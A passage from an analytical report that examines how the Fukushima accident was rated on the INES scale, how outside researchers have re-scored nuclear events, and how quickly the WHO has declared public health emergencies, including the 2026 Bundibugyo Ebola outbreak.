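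Combining the reactors would have changed the level only if the total release had been much smaller. For example, a release of 90,000 TBq would exceed 50,000 TBq as one event, but split evenly among three reactors it would be 30,000 TBq each. At Fukushima, rating the reactors together let NISA assign a level when it could estimate the site's total release but not yet each reactor's share. NISA's notification, published by the Dutch documentation centre Laka, describes the amount from each reactor as "unspecified".

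### NISA's explanation and the alternatives

NISA spokesman Hidehiko Nishiyama said the upgrade had taken about a month because of a delay in obtaining reliable monitoring results, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Japan ups Fukushima nuke crisis severity to 7, same as Chernobyl* (2011). The Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano reported that he also said that NISA had avoided making statements until it had firm data, and that it could now compare figures from two different methods.

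This is partly correct, because NISA could not have calculated a release of 370,000 TBq on 18 March. Instruments at the plant had failed, and on 15 March officials had to leave the local emergency centre, about 5 kilometres from the plant. Even on 12 April, the Nuclear Safety Commission of Japan's *福島第一原子力発電所から大気中への放射性核種（ヨウ素131、セシウム137）の放出総量の推定的試算値について* (2011) warned that the release was still difficult to estimate accurately.

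But some of the monitoring data was missing only because officials had not processed it. On the morning of 12 March, before the first explosion, Fukushima Prefecture collected airborne dust containing radioactive iodine, caesium and tellurium. The Investigation Committee found that the local headquarters had sent the results of monitoring from 11 to 15 March to the government's emergency secretariat, which left most of them unpublished until 3 June. Those samples alone could not have given a total release, and the early measurements turned out not to be necessary for the level 7 rating. When the NSC recalculated in August with data up to 15 March that it had previously lacked, its estimate fell from 630,000 to 570,000 TBq, still within level 7.

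The unused modelling matters more, but only one of the two models included an estimate of how much radioactive material was released. SPEEDI became a scandal because the government had forecasts of where radioactive material might travel and did not publish them. The NSC first released results in late March, after criticism, according to Asahi Asia & Japan Watch's *NSC releases predicted radiation exposure using extreme conditions*, and NISA published its own runs only from May. Without a release figure, a forecast can show the direction of a plume but not how much radioactive material it contains. Publishing those runs might have helped residents but would not have settled the INES level. The JNES analysis contained a release estimate in the Level 7 range, but NISA's director, who had seen it, set it aside.

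His caution may reflect NISA's place in the industry ministry. Japan's inquiries severely criticised the regulator in general. The Investigation Committee found the regulatory bodies' organisational capabilities insufficient and recommended a new body. The chairman of the parliamentary inquiry, the Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, wrote that the mindset behind the "negligence" existed across Japan. Richard Meserve, a former chairman of the United States regulator, advised both inquiries that oversight should be stronger and that operators should have to put safety above cost and power production, according to Scientific American's *Chaos among Officials Bedeviled Japan During 2011 Tsunami Disaster*.

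These criticisms mainly concern the failure to prevent the accident or manage the emergency. The interim report's account of the rating includes no instruction from the ministry or TEPCO to keep the level down. TEPCO's own fuel-damage figures supported a higher level than the regulator was then using. Even without an order, the ministry's interest in nuclear power could have made officials slower to accept bad news, but the record of the rating decisions does not show whether it did.

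There is better evidence that officials controlled information because they feared its effect. On the afternoon of 12 March NISA's spokesman, Koichiro Nakamura, told reporters that a core meltdown seemed to be occurring. NISA's head then learned that the prime minister's office was concerned about the announcement. He told the press staff to get the office's approval before each briefing and had Nakamura warned to be careful. Nakamura asked to be replaced that evening. By the next day his successors had stopped using the word "meltdown" and said only that the condition of the core was unclear.

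The government placed similar controls on TEPCO. On 13 March the prime minister's office warned the company's president not to publish a photograph of the wrecked Unit 1 building without telling the office first. The following morning NISA officials told the company not to announce a dangerous rise in pressure at Unit 3 before the government did. NISA announced the rise later that morning.

Hironobu Unesaki, a Kyoto University professor quoted by the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, thought the government was trying to avoid unnecessary panic but was "being too cautious". The inquiry's evidence on how officials chose their words fits that description. It does not show that anyone applied the same pressure to the INES level, and NISA did raise the level to 5 within a week of the dispute over "meltdown".

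The best-documented cause is therefore the director's high standard of proof. He declined to act on TEPCO's fuel damage and then on the first JNES estimate because neither was firm evidence that the criterion had been met. The NSC's independence from NISA also seems to have mattered. JNES still advised against using its estimate in April, so the main change was that the NSC, a second government body, had a similar figure and was about to publish it.

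The evidence for Level 5 was available by 15 March, so NISA was about three days late in assigning that rating. The length of the Level 7 delay depends on which evidence should have been enough. It was a week or slightly more if the first adequate basis was the NSC's estimate at the beginning of April, but about two to three weeks if the view that NSC members reportedly gave Edano in late March was already well founded. *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?* (Merrifield, 2011) similarly judged that a higher level was due "a week or two sooner". Jeff Merrifield, a former commissioner of the United States nuclear regulator who by then worked for a power-engineering company, had no obvious reason to exaggerate a nuclear regulator's failings.

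### What the delay changed

The late rating did not delay the evacuation orders. The government had already evacuated people within 20 kilometres of the plant and told those between 20 and 30 kilometres to stay indoors. On 11 April, the day before the upgrade, it announced further evacuations in places where people might receive more than 20 millisieverts over the following year. It based that decision on expected doses and international radiation standards. Hirose said on 12 April that the new INES level would not lead to a review of the 20-kilometre zone.

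Delays in measuring contamination and estimating releases may still have harmed people, because officials needed similar information to decide whom to evacuate. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima moved to Level 7* noted that Iitate, a village about 30 kilometres north-west of the plant, had unusually heavy contamination even though it lay outside the original evacuation zone. Iitate was among the places the government named for evacuation on 11 April, and officials expected the evacuation to take another month. Earlier and better use of the monitoring results might have led to an earlier evacuation order, whereas an earlier Level 7 rating would not have required anyone to leave.

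The delay also misled the public about the trend. The largest releases took place around 15 and 16 March, when the official level was 4. By the time NISA announced Level 7, the NSC estimated that the plant was releasing less than one terabecquerel an hour. Merrifield wrote that the announcement increased fears that the accident was getting worse, when it was a late measure of what had already happened.

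Edano apologised that day to Fukushima's residents, the Japanese people and the international community for the disaster. Bradsher, Tabuchi and Pollack (2011) reported that officials struggled to explain the month's delay and were on the defensive about whether they had withheld information to avoid alarming people. This is evidence that reporters were suspicious that day, but it doesn't show how much the late rating reduced public trust. By then the public had other reasons to distrust the government, including the unpublished forecasts.

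### Was Level 7 too high?

Near the top of its announcement, NISA said that Fukushima had the same rating as Chernobyl but that its release was about a tenth as large. Nishiyama added that nobody at Fukushima had died of acute radiation sickness, compared with about 30 people at Chernobyl, and that the reactors had not exploded. TEPCO, however, said the same day that the total release might eventually exceed Chernobyl's. It did not, and the World Nuclear Association's *Fukushima* puts even NISA's higher June estimate at only about 15% of the Chernobyl figure.

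Merrifield thought that the upgrade came late and that the new rating might be too high. Besides Fukushima's smaller release, he pointed out that Chernobyl's burning graphite had spread contamination over a much larger area, and that Japan had evacuated residents and restricted food far more quickly than the Soviet authorities had. He suggested that the IAEA reconsider its criteria.

The scale, by design, does not take into account how well an evacuation went, so the argument about evacuation and food does not show that NISA misapplied it. Every official estimate of the amount released put Fukushima well inside Level 7.

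The comparison of releases exposes a weakness in the scale, because Level 7 has no upper limit. If Level 7 began at 50,000 TBq and the scale continued in its usual tenfold steps, Level 8 would begin at 500,000 TBq and Level 9 at 5 million. Chernobyl would just reach Level 9, while Fukushima would be at Level 7 on NISA's April estimate and Level 8 on its June estimate. Readers can't see that difference from the shared rating of 7 alone, so NISA had good reason to publish the 10% figure with it.

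NISA called all four of its ratings provisional, and the expert subcommittee was to replace them with an official level after the accident ended. In a reference text updated in March 2024, Japan's Ministry of the Environment (2013) still described the accident as "provisionally rated Level 7".

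## Do outside re-ratings of nuclear events agree with the official ones?

Japan's regulator rated Fukushima too low for weeks, but one accident cannot show whether national authorities usually do so. Researchers outside those authorities have scored decades of nuclear events by other methods. In 2011 the geophysicist David Smythe proposed a scale based on the amount of radioactive material released. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) compared INES levels with Smythe's scale and with the cost of each event.

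Their scores generally rise with the INES level, but some are much higher or lower than that level would suggest. Most of these differences occur because the researchers measured something that INES does not. Both projects compared levels but not how long each took to appear, so their results cannot show whether Fukushima's delay was typical.

### Scoring accidents by their release

Smythe, in *Nuclear accidents*, argues that INES is unfit for purpose because Fukushima and Chernobyl share Level 7. His alternative, the Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale (NAMS), works like the magnitude scale for earthquakes. It has no upper limit, and each whole step means ten times as large a release:

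M = log₁₀(20 × R)

R is the release to the atmosphere in terabecquerels (TBq) of iodine-131 equivalent, converted as in INES. The factor of 20 keeps the magnitudes close to the INES levels of some reference events. Japan's June 2011 estimate of 770,000 TBq gives Fukushima a magnitude of log₁₀(20 × 770,000), or 7.2. A later outside estimate of the release raises it to 7.5.

Smythe found 33 accidents in 60 years with good enough data. Some of his results are close to the INES level and others are far from it:

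| Accident | INES level | Smythe's magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986 | 7 | 8.0 |
| Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 | 5 | 7.9 |
| Fukushima, Japan, 2011 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 | 6 | 7.3 |
| Seversk, Russia, 1993 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Windscale fire, United Kingdom, 1957 | 5 | 4.6 |
| Paks, Hungary, 2003 | 3 | 3.9 |
| Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 | 4 | 1.6 |

The official rating of Three Mile Island looks much too low, since Smythe (2011) places the accident above Fukushima. In *Appendix*, he used a release of 3.7 million TBq, ten times the official figure, because he believes the authorities under-reported the release. He cites studies of cancer rates near the plant, which he acknowledges are controversial. He adds that even the official 370,000 TBq would give a magnitude of 6.9.

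However, the official figure consists almost entirely of noble gases such as xenon. INES gives these almost no weight when converting releases to iodine-131, because the body does not retain them. The presidential commission that investigated the accident estimated that only about 15 curies of iodine escaped, or roughly 0.6 TBq. That gives a magnitude of about 1, and a release ten times larger would give only 2. But Smythe left out the noble gases at Tokaimura, where he counted 2 TBq of iodine and ignored about 160 TBq of gas. The high magnitude for Three Mile Island therefore depends on an inconsistent conversion. The accident's Level 5 rating reflects the severe damage to the reactor core, which Smythe's scale does not measure.

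Tokaimura's official rating is higher than its magnitude on Smythe's scale, for a similar reason. Workers at a small fuel plant accidentally started a nuclear chain reaction in a mixing tank, and two of them died from the radiation. A single radiation death is enough for Level 4, however small the release. Smythe's magnitude is based only on the release, so it can't be used to check the other parts of a rating.

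Outside raters also disagree with one another. Published estimates for a 1967 incident at Lake Karachay, a contaminated lake in the Soviet Union, range from about 20 TBq to 190,000 TBq. An earlier writer used the highest figure to assign Level 6, but Smythe calculated 5,600 TBq, which is Level 5.

### Scoring events by their cost

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette searched news reports, regulatory filings and academic papers for events at civilian nuclear facilities, from uranium mines to waste stores, that had killed someone or caused at least $50,000 in property damage. For each event they added up costs such as destroyed property, clean-up, evacuation, lost output and fines, plus $6 million for each death. They found 174 events between 1946 and 2014, but found INES levels for only 72 of them.

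Cost did rise with the INES level. The line that Wheatley and colleagues fitted was:

log₁₀(cost in millions of dollars) = 0.64 + 0.43 × INES level

Each extra level multiplied the cost by about 2.7, well short of the scale's tenfold steps. Levels 3 and 4 did not differ significantly in cost. The fitted line predicts about $4.5 billion for a Level 7 accident, while the researchers estimated Fukushima's cost at $166 billion. Fukushima would need a level of 10.6 to fit the line.

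That number became the project's best-known result, but it does not show that Japan's final rating was wrong, because INES stops at 7 and no rater could have chosen 10 or 11. It means that Fukushima cost about 37 times as much as the fitted line predicted, not that the accident was thousands of times worse than a typical Level 7 accident, as extra INES levels would suggest.

The cost estimates themselves have changed a great deal. Hakner (2016), in *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say*, listed the results from an enlarged set of 216 events, with Chernobyl now costing eight times as much as in the 2015 paper. Two of the three researchers then worked with nuclear specialists on a new database, which Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, described as much higher in quality than the earlier one. Their estimates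 include more of the indirect costs:

| Estimated cost, in billions of dollars | 2015 | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | 32 | 259 | 213–356 |
| Fukushima | 166 | 166 | 244–415 |
| Three Mile Island | 2.8 | 11 | 110–225 |

Whether an official rating agrees with an outside cost ranking may depend on which ranking is used. Fukushima is the costliest accident in the 2015 ranking and Chernobyl is the costliest in the 2016 one, while the 2018 cost ranges for the two overlap. Most of the 2018 figure for Three Mile Island is the cost of safety improvements at other plants around the world. The researchers say this cost could reasonably be excluded because the improvements were beneficial.

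Cost also depends on decisions made after the event. In 2007 an earthquake shut down all seven reactors at Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. The 2018 paper puts the cost at $12.6–16.1 billion, mostly for lost electricity production, yet the event was Level 0. A 1982 accident at Chernobyl's first reactor was Level 5 but cost at most $100 million. Both mismatches between cost and level would occur even if the rater applied INES correctly.

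### What would count as under-rating

Some low ratings follow from the rules of the scale, such as the Level 3 cap on events that only weaken a plant's safety provisions. Wheatley and colleagues give the example of a near miss with a 10% chance of becoming a Level 7 accident. On a scale where each level is ten times as severe as the one below, that risk is equivalent to Level 6, but the rating would still be Level 3. A critic could fairly object that INES understates near misses, but the national authority would have had to apply the cap.

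Hindsight accounts for other differences. Smythe's magnitudes for Fukushima rely on release estimates from June and October 2011, which nobody had in March. Accidents before 1990 had no INES level at the time, and those who later assigned one were not always national authorities. Smythe took his levels for several early accidents at Sellafield, the British site that includes Windscale, from a paper by Geoffrey Webb and colleagues. IAEA's *The INES Scale* advises against applying the latest method to past events, because the method has changed.

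This history also complicates the 2015 paper's most direct suggestion of under-rating. After 1980, INES levels fell more than costs did, which the researchers thought might mean raters had been underestimating events since then. But whoever assigned levels to older events probably started with the famous accidents, which would make the earlier average look high. The 2018 database also contains few minor incidents from before 1990.

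A better test would give outside raters the INES manual and the evidence available on a particular date, without telling them the official level. Neither project did this. The 2018 database, with about 900 events, came closest, but it uses the official level wherever one could be found and ratings based on the manual only for the rest, so it doesn't check the official ratings. How often national authorities under-rate events remains unknown.

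### Events that have no level

Missing ratings may conceal more about nuclear events than inaccurate ratings do. In the 2015 data, 74% of events in Western Europe had an INES level, compared with 26% in Asia and 20% in North America. Some of the gap exists because countries joined INES at different times. The United States announced only "limited participation" in 1992 and expanded it about a decade later. Some of the missing levels may also be in national documents that the researchers did not find.

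The IAEA does not publish a full historical list of nuclear events. According to the 2018 paper, the IAEA's restricted database for regulators and research institutions holds about 4,000 events, of which only about 400 have an INES level. Rose and Sweeting (2016), who estimated how often reactor cores melt, had to use data from the Guardian newspaper and from Sovacool instead. They found that the industry had learned either a little from past accidents or nothing, depending on which data they used.

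The IAEA publishes recent events that countries choose to post. In November 2026, its *Events* listed 24, of which 11 had a level. For those 11, the median time from event to report was 87 days. Mexico reported a theft of medical isotopes after three days, while South Korea took 581 days to post a Level 3 exposure of two semiconductor workers. These are delays in telling other countries, and a regulator may have published its rating at home much earlier. Some overexposures are also discovered only when someone checks a worker's dose records.

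Iran reported all 13 events without a level. Twelve were military strikes on or near sites such as the Natanz nuclear facility, the Bushehr power plant and factories that use radioactive sources. Iran had an obvious interest in publicising the attacks, and it reported several within a day. But readers cannot tell from a blank level whether the regulator considered an event harmless, had not yet assessed it or preferred not to say. One of the reports described severe damage to an installation that uses gamma radiation for sterilisation.

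In the most serious recent case, no country accepted that an event had occurred on its territory. In early October 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance produced in nuclear reactors. The French institute IRSN used the measurements to estimate that 100 to 300 TBq had escaped somewhere between the Volga and the Urals. The suspected source was Mayak, a Russian complex in that region that reprocesses used nuclear fuel. Russia's state nuclear company denied this, and no state reported an accident to the IAEA.

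INES counts each becquerel of ruthenium-106 as six of iodine-131, so IRSN's estimate is equivalent to 600 to 1,800 TBq of iodine-131. The manual's range for Level 5 is hundreds to thousands of terabecquerels. Outsiders could therefore work out an approximate level from measurements taken far from the source, but the scale has no procedure for assigning an official level when the responsible state denies the event.

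### The IAEA's response and the case for national rating

*Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) recommended replacing INES with continuous measures of release or cost, published for as many events as possible. The IAEA concentrated instead on how countries use the existing scale. Its 2014 guidance told national authorities how to communicate provisional and minimum ratings, which Japan had handled badly. According to the IAEA, a 2018 draft of a new manual took account of Fukushima, updated the technical data behind the criteria and added a chapter on public communication. Patricia Milligan, the American official who chaired the review, expected the manual to make the use of INES more consistent.

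The new manual appears not to have replaced the old one. *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) Participation*, a directive that the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reissued in January 2026, still tells staff to use the 2008 edition. The reissue updated titles and references but not the rating procedure. Under that procedure, staff should usually propose a level within 48 hours of deciding that the report can be shared, or a provisional level if they need longer to estimate the consequences. A regulator can therefore meet the target long after the event.

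Both the 2014 guidance and this directive leave the decision with national authorities, and there are good reasons for them to make the first rating. A national regulator can enter a plant, question its staff and demand its records. Of the 11 rated events on the IAEA's list, eight involved people exposed to radiation or contaminated. The others were the Mexican theft, a package delivered to the wrong address and faulty steam valves at a Spanish plant. No foreign monitoring station could have detected any of these, so an international rater would have depended on the same national authorities for its facts.

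Sovereignty is another reason, because states take part in INES voluntarily. Nuclear Engineering International reported that 69 countries had adopted the scale. Some of them might report fewer events if another body could overrule their ratings, although nobody has tested this.

Legal access does not guarantee that the public will hear about an event. *Meltdown or Mishap?* (Biello, 2008) describes a near-accident at an American nuclear fuel plant that closed for seven months. Secrecy rules meant to keep information from terrorists delayed public disclosure. Gregory Jaczko, one of the regulator's commissioners, said "this was something we should have reported initially".

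National authorities' access to evidence gives them a clear advantage in rating a faulty valve or an overexposed worker, but a much smaller one in rating large releases, which are the accidents other countries most need to know about. Radioactive material that crosses a border gives those countries their own evidence, as it did in 2017.

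## How quickly and how credibly does the WHO declare health emergencies?

The country where a nuclear event occurs sets its official level. For disease outbreaks, states have given only the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) the power to declare an international emergency (a PHEIC). The speed of these declarations has varied, and some have come very late. In 2026 the Director-General declared an Ebola emergency 12 days after WHO first heard of the outbreak, but the declaration for an earlier Ebola outbreak in the same part of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) took eleven and a half months. Some declarations were delayed because WHO lacked the evidence it needed, and others because its advisers opposed a declaration even when WHO had the evidence.

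### From first report to declaration

The process normally starts with the state where the outbreak occurs. *Global Public Health Security* lists the four questions that national officials must answer under the IHR. They ask whether the event seriously harms public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it has a significant chance of spreading to other countries, and whether it could well lead other states to restrict travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment, so a state that investigates slowly can meet the deadline months into an outbreak. For a few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS, states must report even a single case.

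The Director-General then decides whether the event meets the three criteria for a PHEIC: it is extraordinary, it poses a risk to other states through international spread, and it may require a coordinated response. The IHR set no threshold for any of these criteria, either as a case count or as a probability.

The Director-General must consult the affected state before declaring an emergency. If they agree that there is one, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee which temporary recommendations to issue, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026). The committee has to consider the declaration itself beforehand only if they disagree. With the state's agreement, the Director-General can therefore declare an emergency before convening the committee, but none had done so until 2026.

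Since September 2025 the Director-General has also had to consider whether a PHEIC qualifies as a "pandemic emergency", a higher tier. The disease must be spreading widely to and within multiple states, overwhelming health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing these things. It must also require rapid international action involving the whole of government and society. The new tier partly addresses a complaint from the COVID-19 committee, which in January 2020 criticised the "restrictive and binary nature" of the PHEIC. But because the tier sits above the PHEIC, a committee that is unsure whether to recommend a declaration still has no milder option.

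The affected state cannot veto a declaration, but it usually runs the clinics and laboratories that produce the first evidence, and it counts the cases. Its agreement also lets WHO use the quicker of the two legal routes. Even when WHO learns of an outbreak from other sources, it needs samples and patient records to identify the disease and establish how far it has spread.

### Five declarations compared

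The time from WHO's first report of an outbreak to its declaration has varied from less than two weeks to almost a year:

| Outbreak | PHEIC declared | Time since WHO first heard | Reported cases | Reported deaths | Committee's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 4½ months | About 1,700 | About 930 | In favour at its first meeting |
| Ebola, DRC | 17 July 2019 | 11½ months | 2,501 | 1,668 | In favour at its fourth meeting |
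| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 1 month | About 7,800 | 170 | In favour at its second meeting |
| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | 2½ months | More than 16,000 | 5 | No consensus |
| Bundibugyo Ebola, DRC and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | 12 days | 246 suspected | 80 suspected | Not yet convened |

The case counts do not show how strict WHO was each time. Mpox had killed five people among more than 16,000 reported cases, whereas two-thirds of the reported Ebola patients in 2019 had died. Reported cases also depend on how many people the authorities have tested. The two Ebola outbreaks in the DRC are the closest comparison, because both affected the same provinces and involved armed conflict. WHO declared the earlier one an emergency after about ten times as many reported cases and 21 times as many deaths as the later one.

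Most of the delay in declaring the West African Ebola emergency came before any committee had met. Ebola had spread from Guinea to neighbouring countries by the end of March 2014, but the Director-General did not convene a committee until August. International spread was then one of the stated reasons for declaring an emergency. *Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) has Declared Twice in 2014* describes how WHO had declared polio a PHEIC that May because the virus was spreading internationally. Having independent experts on the committee does little to prevent delay if the Director-General waits to convene them.

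The COVID-19 committee had a better excuse for waiting. Jee (2020), a member of the committee, reports in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* that its 15 members met on 22 and 23 January 2020. They could not agree, and Villarreal (2022) notes that they asked the Chinese authorities for more data. China controlled most of the evidence because nearly all the known patients were there.

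The committee already accepted on 23 January that the virus was passing from person to person. When it recommended a declaration a week later, it cited the additional cases in other countries. If the evidence was sufficient at the first meeting, the declaration was seven days late. During that week, confirmed cases worldwide rose from fewer than 600 to about 7,800, though part of the increase was due to wider testing.

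With so little reliable information available, a week's delay is hard to call a clear case of under-rating. Opinio Juris' *The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2020) objects on legal rather than medical grounds, arguing that WHO and its advisers did not properly interpret and apply the criteria that states had agreed. A criterion based on the *risk* of international spread can be met before any such spread has happened.

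The Director-General and the committee disagreed about whether to declare an emergency over mpox. At the first meeting, in June 2022, members noted that few patients were severely ill but that the virus was spreading in countries with no previous outbreaks. They were divided, and the committee advised against a declaration. After the second meeting, the Director-General declared an emergency anyway. He had the same information as the committee, so the disagreement was about how serious the situation had to be to justify a declaration. His decision was the first evidence that the committee's advice does not bind the Director-General in practice.

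### The three refusals before July 2019

The Ebola outbreak that began in the DRC in August 2018 is the clearest case of a delay that a lack of evidence cannot explain. The WHO's emergency committee met in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019, and advised against a declaration each time. By the third meeting, the outbreak had affected more than 2,100 people, and two people had died of Ebola in neighbouring Uganda. The Lancet's *The politics of PHEIC* (2019) reported that the decision surprised most observers. The Director-General accepted the advice but insisted that the outbreak was still an emergency.

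In June the committee called the outbreak "an extraordinary event, with risk of international spread" and acknowledged that the Ugandan cases were international spread. But it advised against declaring an emergency because it thought formal temporary recommendations would not improve the response. A declaration could also have led other countries to restrict trade and travel.

Johan Giesecke of the Karolinska Institute replied to the critics on behalf of a WHO advisory group. KFF's *Opinion Piece Clarifies Role Of Public Health Emergency Of International Concern Designation* quotes him as saying that the decision belongs to the Director-General.

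The criteria for declaring an emergency are that the event is extraordinary, threatens other states and potentially requires a coordinated response. The committee had accepted the first two, and the large international response already under way suggests that the event met the third as well. The committee's reasoning can be defended as practical advice, since that response had already begun and a declaration would not have produced a vaccine or made the roads safer. However, the criteria do not include whether a declaration would help.

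If WHO declares a PHEIC only when a declaration would be useful, the absence of one could mean either that the danger is limited or that the danger is great but the label would add nothing. An outsider who reads a PHEIC as a hazard rating cannot tell which without reading the committee's statement.

The committee changed its advice on 17 July 2019, about a month after the third refusal. Its main stated reason was the first confirmed case in Goma, which members described as a city of two million people and "the gateway to the rest of the DRC and the world". Goma is on the border with Rwanda, so a case there increased the risk to other countries, but it was weaker evidence of international spread than the deaths in Uganda that the committee had already considered. Members also said the world needed to "take notice and redouble our efforts". *Ebola Emergency Shadowed By Cross-Border Risks, Funding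 Gaps & Vaccine Challenges* (Fletcher, 2019) reported that the declaration might bring more aid to the area.

If the Ugandan deaths were enough to justify declaring an emergency, WHO under-rated the outbreak for about a month. Critics who thought the risk of regional spread was enough would count a longer delay, because the committee had called that risk very high before the Goma case. The legal scholar David Fidler wrote an article in 2019 on the dispute over these decisions. Later researchers cite it among several criticisms of WHO for responding slowly and treating states unequally.

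### Studies of the committees' reasoning

In *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*, Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020) reviewed 66 committee statements about nine events, including influenza, polio, Ebola, Zika and the start of COVID-19. They recorded which of the three criteria for declaring an emergency the committee used in each statement and how it explained its decision. They found that committees often interpreted the criteria vaguely and inconsistently, and often did not explain which ones an event had met.

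Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein (2025), in *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, extended the analysis to 101 statements from ten committees, issued between April 2009 and November 2023. Seven of the committees led to a declaration. One researcher coded the statements without a fixed list of categories, and all three then agreed on the main themes.

Their examples show committees treating similar facts as reasons for opposite decisions:

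| Consideration | Where it supported declaring | Where it did not lead to a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Spread between people | | Its absence counted against declaring MERS, a respiratory disease, in 2013–2015; its presence did not suffice for COVID-19 on 23 January 2020 |
| Spread to other countries or regions | Ebola in 2014, Zika in 2016 | Ebola in the DRC in June 2019 |
| Gaps in knowledge | Zika in 2016 | COVID-19 on 23 January 2020, when members asked for more data |
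| An "extraordinary" event | | Ebola in the DRC, which the committee called extraordinary in June 2019 |
| Drawing the world's attention | Ebola in July 2019; also a reason to keep the COVID-19 emergency in place | |

Gaps in knowledge affect timing more than the other factors do. When little is known about a new disease, a committee could conclude that it may be worse than it looks, or that there is not yet enough evidence to act. Both views are reasonable, but governments will find it hard to predict when a declaration will come if the committee moves between them. In the Zika case, members recommended a declaration partly because they knew so little about what was causing clusters of neurological disorders and birth defects.

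Hemmat and colleagues also found that committees have become more open. Statements before the COVID-19 pandemic averaged 1,020 words, and later ones averaged 2,992. The mpox statements were the first to work through all three criteria and describe the disagreement among members. Committees also began to report their members' conflicts of interest. When WHO ended the mpox emergency in May 2023, however, the committee discussed the three criteria less explicitly.

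Neither study shows how often WHO declared too late. A committee can explain a good decision poorly. The older statements were also so brief that some of the apparent inconsistency could come from what the committees left out, including differences between the events. Hemmat and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see the private deliberations. Their results are stronger evidence about credibility, because outsiders have to judge the committee by the reasons it publishes.

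Governments in Africa no longer depend only on WHO for such a rating, because the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), an African Union agency, can declare its own continental emergencies. *From PHEIC to PHECs* presents this as a way for Africa to have more say in health security, and notes long-standing criticism of who sits on WHO's committees and how they deliberate. In August 2024 Africa CDC declared an emergency over a new mpox epidemic one day before WHO did. Having a second rater makes an unexplained delay by WHO easier to notice, though both agencies rely on much the same national data.

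### The 2026 Ebola declaration

On 5 May 2026 WHO received an alert about an unknown and often fatal illness in Mongbwalu, a gold-mining area in the DRC's Ituri province. Four health workers had died within four days. A rapid response team investigated in depth on 13 May, as WHO (2026) reported in its first notice about the outbreak.

A provincial laboratory first tested 20 samples with a standard Ebola test that could not detect Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus behind most Ebola outbreaks. All 20 were negative. The national laboratory in Kinshasa identified Bundibugyo virus on 15 May, having found it in eight of 13 samples. The same day, Uganda confirmed a case in an elderly man who had travelled from the DRC and died in Kampala. A second traveller tested positive there on 16 May, with no apparent link to the first.

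Early on 17 May the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared the outbreak a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives his reasons under each criterion. The event was extraordinary because there were 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, health workers were among the dead, and no vaccine or treatment was approved for this virus. The second criterion, international spread, was met because the two patients in Kampala had already carried the disease across a border. The third was met because countries needed to coordinate their surveillance and response and find out how large the outbreak was.

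The Director-General also inferred from limited data that the outbreak was probably much larger than the authorities had detected. The evidence was eight positive results among 13 samples, two unconnected travellers within 24 hours and clusters of deaths across Ituri. He treated the uncertainty as a reason to act, whereas in January 2020 it had led the committee to ask for more data.

In a briefing on 20 May (WHO, 2026), Tedros said he was the first Director-General to declare a PHEIC before convening a committee, and that the need for urgent action had justified it. Before declaring it, he consulted the health ministers of the DRC and Uganda, as the rules require. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him that the epidemic was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency.

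Declaring before consulting the committee therefore saved about two days, but Tedros needed the affected states' agreement to do so. He thanked both governments for their "frankness in assessing the risk". He needed their continued cooperation, so his praise is weak evidence of how open they were, but their actions fit the description. The DRC's health ministry announced the outbreak on the day the national laboratory identified the virus, and Uganda confirmed its first case that same day. Because both states were willing, the 2026 declaration doesn't show how fast WHO would move if a state resisted.

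WHO's speed led to one small error. The original declaration included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, but a second test on that patient was negative, and WHO corrected the text the same day. The correction did not affect the rating, which was based on much stronger evidence.

### How long the virus had spread undetected

Estimates of when the outbreak began moved earlier as investigators learned more. WHO's first notice listed a health worker who became ill on 24 April as the earliest known suspected case. It described a "four-week detection gap", although its dates give about three weeks. By 20 May, officials knew of a confirmed death on 20 April, four days before the health worker fell ill. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that officials now believed the virus had circulated for "a couple months" and that a super-spreader event in early May, possibly a funeral, had accelerated the outbreak.

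Researchers at the DRC's National Institute for Biomedical Research and their partners later compared the genomes of 139 virus samples. Mutations accumulate over time, so the differences between genomes indicate roughly when the viruses last shared an ancestor. The researchers' middle estimate was mid-March, with a range from about February to April. The outbreak could have started earlier, because samples from May and June may not include every early chain of infection. In August WHO's Africa director, Mohamed Janabi, said the outbreak began in February, according to Semafor's *Ebola spread undetected for months, WHO says* (2026). The virus had therefore probably been spreading for two to three months before anyone identified it.

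The genome study also estimated that the outbreak doubled in size every 11.7 days, with a plausible range of about 7 to 17 days. If it had grown steadily at the 11.7-day rate from mid-March, it would have become about 20 times larger before WHO received the alert on 5 May, then doubled again by the declaration on 17 May. Waiting another two days for the committee would have added a further 13%. These figures are rough, but they show that earlier detection could have done far more to limit the outbreak than a faster decision by WHO.

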